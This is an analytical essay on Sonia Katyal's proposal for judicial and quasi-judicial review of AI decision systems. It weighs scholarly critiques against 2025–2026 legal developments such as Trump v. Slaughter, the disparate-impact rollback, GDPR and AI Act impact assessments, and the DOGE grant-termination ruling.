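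Ely wanted judges to look at how a distribution came about, while Katyal wants reviewers to demand "a deeper, more substantive equality", using metrics that address existing inequalities. She accepts the criticism that Ely neglected substance. She could add that Ely made substantive choices too, as Tribe and Ackerman argued and, according to Doerfler and Moyn, most scholars soon agreed. Katyal is open about her own substantive choices, but this means she can't use Ely's defense that judges only check the process, so a reviewer who decides how equal the results should be needs some other source of authority.

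Katyal extends Ely's argument to private industry, which raises another difficulty because the Fourteenth Amendment mostly does not bind companies. A company that scores job applicants also does not claim to represent them the way a legislature claims to represent its voters. Katyal can reply that she is proposing new protections, modeled on the Constitution, that lawmakers could impose on companies. Ely had to explain why unelected judges should overrule elected lawmakers. Companies are not elected, so a law that lets an outside body review their algorithms needs much less justification. Katyal does not make this point, but it means she may not need Ely's theory to defend such review at all.

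### Challenges from other scholars

Scholars have cited the essay in passing, but none appears to have published a sustained reply by December 2026. The most useful challenges to its argument come from work that is not about the essay.

Katyal quotes Huq's finding that the problems of equality, due process and privacy are only "weakly constrained by constitutional norms" to show that AI needs more oversight. But the finding also counts against her hope of reviving due process and equal protection in the courts. In *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq argues that people mostly enforce constitutional rights through individual lawsuits, while the harms of machine learning come from design choices that affect everyone. He prefers a mix of regulation in advance and group litigation afterward. If a parent in Allegheny got one score corrected, the county would still predict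 removals for every other family.

Writing about criminal justice, Huq (2019) proposed a different test for racial fairness, based on the net burden an algorithm places on a racial minority. Applying it to Allegheny would mean determining whether the tool leaves Black families better or worse off overall, including the harm of needless investigations and the benefit of finding children in danger. A smaller gap with white families would not be enough to show that Black families are better off.

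AI can also sort people into groups that no anti-discrimination law covers. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) gives examples such as dog owners, sad teens and gamblers, as well as groups defined by clicking behavior or web traffic. The law protects such a group only if it corresponds to a protected one, such as a sex or an ethnicity, which Wachter finds is rare in practice. Katyal writes mainly about demographic minorities, but Ackerman's concern about "anonymous and diffuse" groups applies more strongly to these AI-generated groups, because people can hardly organize around a category they have never heard of.

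Katyal could reply that she wants equal protection for "every person", and that people who can't organize especially need an outside reviewer. The reviewer would still need a way to tell unfair sorting from ordinary sorting, and looking for a history of oppression would not help with groups such as gamblers or dog owners. Wachter proposes asking whether people have control over the criteria used to judge them. An opaque or unstable category can be as hard to escape as a trait someone is born with, which she calls "artificial immutability".

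Doerfler and Moyn doubt that courts protect minorities better than legislatures do. The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws Congress passed to protect people's rights. Doerfler and Moyn argue that judges are no more neutral than other citizens in disputes between a majority and a minority, because judges belong to one or the other. They also argue that courts, in the United States and abroad, are less willing than legislatures to enforce rights that require the government to provide something. They therefore expect courts to deliver formal equality at most, and see legislatures as the more likely source of substantive equality.

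Doerfler and Moyn's view is a serious problem for Katyal, who wants substantive equality from judicial review. The West Virginia case fits their view, since Judge Johnston secured a formula that people could check but would not consider whether the formula cut their care. Katyal can answer that she also allows for independent bodies outside the courts, which a legislature could tell to pursue substantive equality. Minorities would then depend on the legislature to create such a body and give it that task, which is close to what Doerfler and Moyn recommend.

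## The essay's proposals and their fate, 2022 to 2026

Katyal uses "judicial review" for three arrangements. The first is ordinary review, in which a court hears a lawsuit, as in West Virginia and Houston. The second is for cases where the lack of regulation makes a lawsuit too difficult. She proposes that independent quasi-judicial bodies, which are institutions outside the courts, hear and decide these complaints much as a court would. Third, she wants review to be "a foundational part of AI-driven architecture", so that whoever builds an AI system must provide for its oversight.

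These arrangements have very different powers. A court can order an agency to stop using a system, and a quasi-judicial body can do whatever its founding law allows. Reviewers inside a company or agency can usually only advise their managers. Katyal often doesn't specify which arrangement she means, and she concedes that it is hard to give a detailed account in a short essay. Her suggestions amount to four proposals.

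### Metrics that produce unequal results

Katyal's most ambitious proposal would give reviewers a say in which metrics AI systems rely on. Reviewers could recommend against adopting a metric that reflects unequal opportunity and could require metrics that address existing inequality.

She draws here on *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), in which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examine statistical tests of fairness. Suppose a company has promoted 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 equally qualified women. If those decisions count as correct, a program that copies them makes no errors for either sex, so it passes a test that compares error rates but fails one that compares promotion rates. Wachter and her coauthors call the error-rate test "bias preserving" and the promotion-rate test "bias transforming". Katyal's reviewers would presumably insist on the promotion-rate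 test.

A court cannot demand this under the Equal Protection Clause, because unequal results without discriminatory intent do not violate the clause. For decades, federal agencies could address such results through their regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The statute bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, and the regulations also barred running a program in ways that had a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people could not sue to enforce the regulations on discriminatory effects, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

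The agencies have given up most of this power. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice removed it from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, followed by the Department of Transportation in June 2026 and the Department of Health and Human Services in July. The Departments of Commerce (2026) and Education (2026) made matching changes, as did the Department of Labor, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026).

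The Justice Department's main legal reason was that the Supreme Court reads Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and that an agency may not extend a statute beyond its best meaning. The department also argued that disparate-impact liability encourages conduct that equal protection forbids, because a hospital or state agency that fears an investigation over a racial gap has to study people's race and may treat racial groups differently to close the gap. The department also deleted passages that let funded programs use race to overcome the effects of earlier barriers.

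Defenders of the old regulations can answer that the Supreme Court never struck them down. In *Sandoval*, the Court assumed they were valid, though it saw "considerable tension" with its earlier cases. In a 2015 housing case, it said that disparate-impact claims help people counter "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". That reasoning applies strongly to machine learning, because a program can reproduce old discrimination even if nobody at the agency wants it to, and an investigator who looks only for a motive may find none.

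LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, points out that HHS issued its rule without inviting public comment, and concludes that people with such claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI". HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it looks for intentional discrimination. That could help if officials picked a formula to exclude a group, but it would do little about the Allegheny tool, where Katyal's concern is the data rather than anyone's motives.

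Other disparate-impact laws remain. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991, and it still applies under the Fair Housing Act. People can sue under both, although the executive order makes such cases a low priority for federal agencies. Some states also have their own laws. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local agencies over "criteria or methods of administration" that have a racially discriminatory effect, which is nearly the wording the Justice Department deleted. An Illinois county that adopted a tool like Allegheny's could therefore face a lawsuit over the tool's results.

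Even under these laws, a reviewer's order to investigate Black and white families at equal rates would classify people by race and so face strict scrutiny. Changing what the tool predicts would be safer. A county could try to predict serious injuries to children instead of removals from the home, which depend on caseworkers and judges. The new measure would apply to every family alike and might also reduce the racial gap. Courts have not fully settled whether officials may choose a neutral measure because of its racial effects, but this approach has a much better chance of being upheld than a racial target.

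### Independent quasi-judicial bodies

Katyal devotes one sentence to quasi-judicial bodies and does not say who would appoint their members or whether their decisions would bind companies and agencies. The members' job security matters most, since Ely trusted judges partly because they have little reason to worry about losing their jobs.

When Katyal wrote, Congress had an established way to provide that security. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive.

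The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire the people who exercise it. He added that an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties.

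This leaves little room at the federal level for the kind of body Katyal wants. Roberts counted making binding rules, filing lawsuits and deciding cases in-house among the FTC's executive powers. A commission that could order a company to stop using a hiring algorithm would almost certainly have executive power too. Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as investigating and reporting. Such an agency could publish a finding that an algorithm was unfair but could not make anyone fix it.

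A body that only decides disputes is harder to classify. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court protected from removal a member of a commission that ruled on compensation claims from people interned or imprisoned during the Second World War. Roberts described the commission as "a solely adjudicatory body" and called the case the only one in which the Court had applied *Humphrey's Executor*. He also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which sit outside the regular federal judiciary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters asked why those courts should be exempt if deciding cases inside the executive branch is an executive power.

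A court ruling on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have been fired or disciplined, is a bad sign for Katyal's proposal. Members of Congress argued in a brief published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen that the board "waits passively for claimants to file appeals", unlike agencies that write regulations and bring cases. A federal appeals court nevertheless held that the board exercises executive power and that Trump could fire its members, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fired member's appeal the day after *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. This leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the Court endorsed it.

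A federal AI tribunal modeled on that board would therefore probably answer to the president. One modeled on the Tax Court might be independent, but the Supreme Court has not yet settled that question. Independence would matter most in complaints about a federal agency's own algorithm, because without it the president would control both the agency and the people reviewing it.

Congress has some ways to limit a president's influence without protecting commission members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. On a commission with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule could give the minority party a veto. But a president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. A commission with too few members to act could not help someone waiting for a decision.

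States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the federal president. Katyal's main examples all involve state or local government. If its constitution allows, a state could create a board whose members serve fixed terms and can inspect secret code or suspend a system. California's privacy agency already has a five-member board, with appointments divided among the governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders, but its rules on automated decisions cover businesses, not government agencies. A state board could not supervise an algorithm that a federal agency uses.

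### Separating the reviewer from the decision-maker

Katyal argues that whoever reviews an AI system should be institutionally separate from it, as courts are from legislatures. Her model is the data protection impact assessment in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An impact assessment is a written study of a system's likely harms and safeguards, normally made before anyone uses it. The GDPR requires one when an organization plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

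Katyal describes an official "controller" that writes the assessment and is separate from the organization that processes the data. She says this puts the controller "in the same position as a judge". Her source for the separation is a blog post on Medium, and she has misunderstood the roles.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the controller as the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Many controllers do all the processing themselves, but a controller that hires a processor is the processor's customer.

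If the GDPR had applied to Katyal's cases, West Virginia's Bureau for Medical Services would have been the controller and its contractor, APS, the processor. Katyal's "judge" would therefore have been the bureau that cut off the extra spending. In the Houston case, the "judge" would have been the school district that was using the scores against teachers.

Article 35 requires the controller to consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and to seek the views of the people affected where appropriate, but the controller still makes the decision. The controller may not dismiss the officer for doing the job.

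Article 36 provides real outside review. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, the controller must consult the national data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can ban the processing. Because the authority is independent of the controller, this review would have been a much better model for Katyal's argument. But the controller makes the initial judgment about risk, so a controller that plays down the danger may never have to consult the authority.

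The EU has since adopted a second assessment that is closer to Katyal's concerns. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The requirement also covers organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. All of these organizations must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups face, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints.

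Here too, the organization assesses itself. It must notify a public authority of the results, but under Article 27 it does not have to wait for approval. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well these assessments protect people.

### Due process for people judged by AI

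Katyal lastly proposes that people should be able to learn the reasons for an automated decision and challenge it. Procedural due process claims led to some progress toward this in West Virginia and Houston, but they are of little use against private companies, or to people who never find out that a program was used to judge them.

A 2026 ruling on humanities grants shows that people can successfully challenge AI-assisted decisions on other grounds. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) described this as the largest mass termination in the agency's history. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, picked the grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination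 of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported that the lead DOGE staff admitted under questioning that they had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. They did not tell the chatbot how they defined the term, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

McMahon ruled for the grant holders in May 2026 and permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. CBS News reported the ruling's findings that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection and that no statute authorized them. None of these three grounds is procedural due process, and none depends on how ChatGPT works internally, because what the staff had asked it to find was enough to support the ruling. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quoted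 McMahon as finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected traits.

The case supports Katyal's view that lawsuits can expose automated decisions, since the staff described their use of ChatGPT in sworn testimony. It also shows that officials are still bound by the Constitution when they have a chatbot do the sorting. But it is less useful against a system like Allegheny's, whose users never ask it to look for race. The plaintiffs also included national scholarly associations, which can afford a year of litigation more easily than most people who lose a benefit.

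In Europe, people have gained a right to an explanation from private companies as well. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Houston teachers could not have won this much, because Judge Smith's remedy would have left SAS's secrets intact.

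Amit Haim's *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) challenges the reliance on outside review, arguing that courts and legislatures lack the capacity to oversee agency algorithms and that agencies therefore need internal rules for them. The argument is persuasive because a judge sees an algorithm only after somebody sues, and by then an agency may have used it for years, as in West Virginia. Allegheny County, by contrast, let supervisors override its tool without waiting for a court order.

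Katyal can reply that internal rules last only as long as an agency's leaders want them. HHS removed its decades-old rule on discriminatory effects without asking for comment. West Virginia's internal appeals did not fix its secret algorithm, and the state replaced it only after a judge intervened. An agency probably needs rules like Haim's for everyday decisions, but it is more likely to follow them if someone outside the agency can hold it to account. For federal agencies, *Slaughter* strengthens Katyal's case for using the ordinary courts, because a president still cannot fire their judges.
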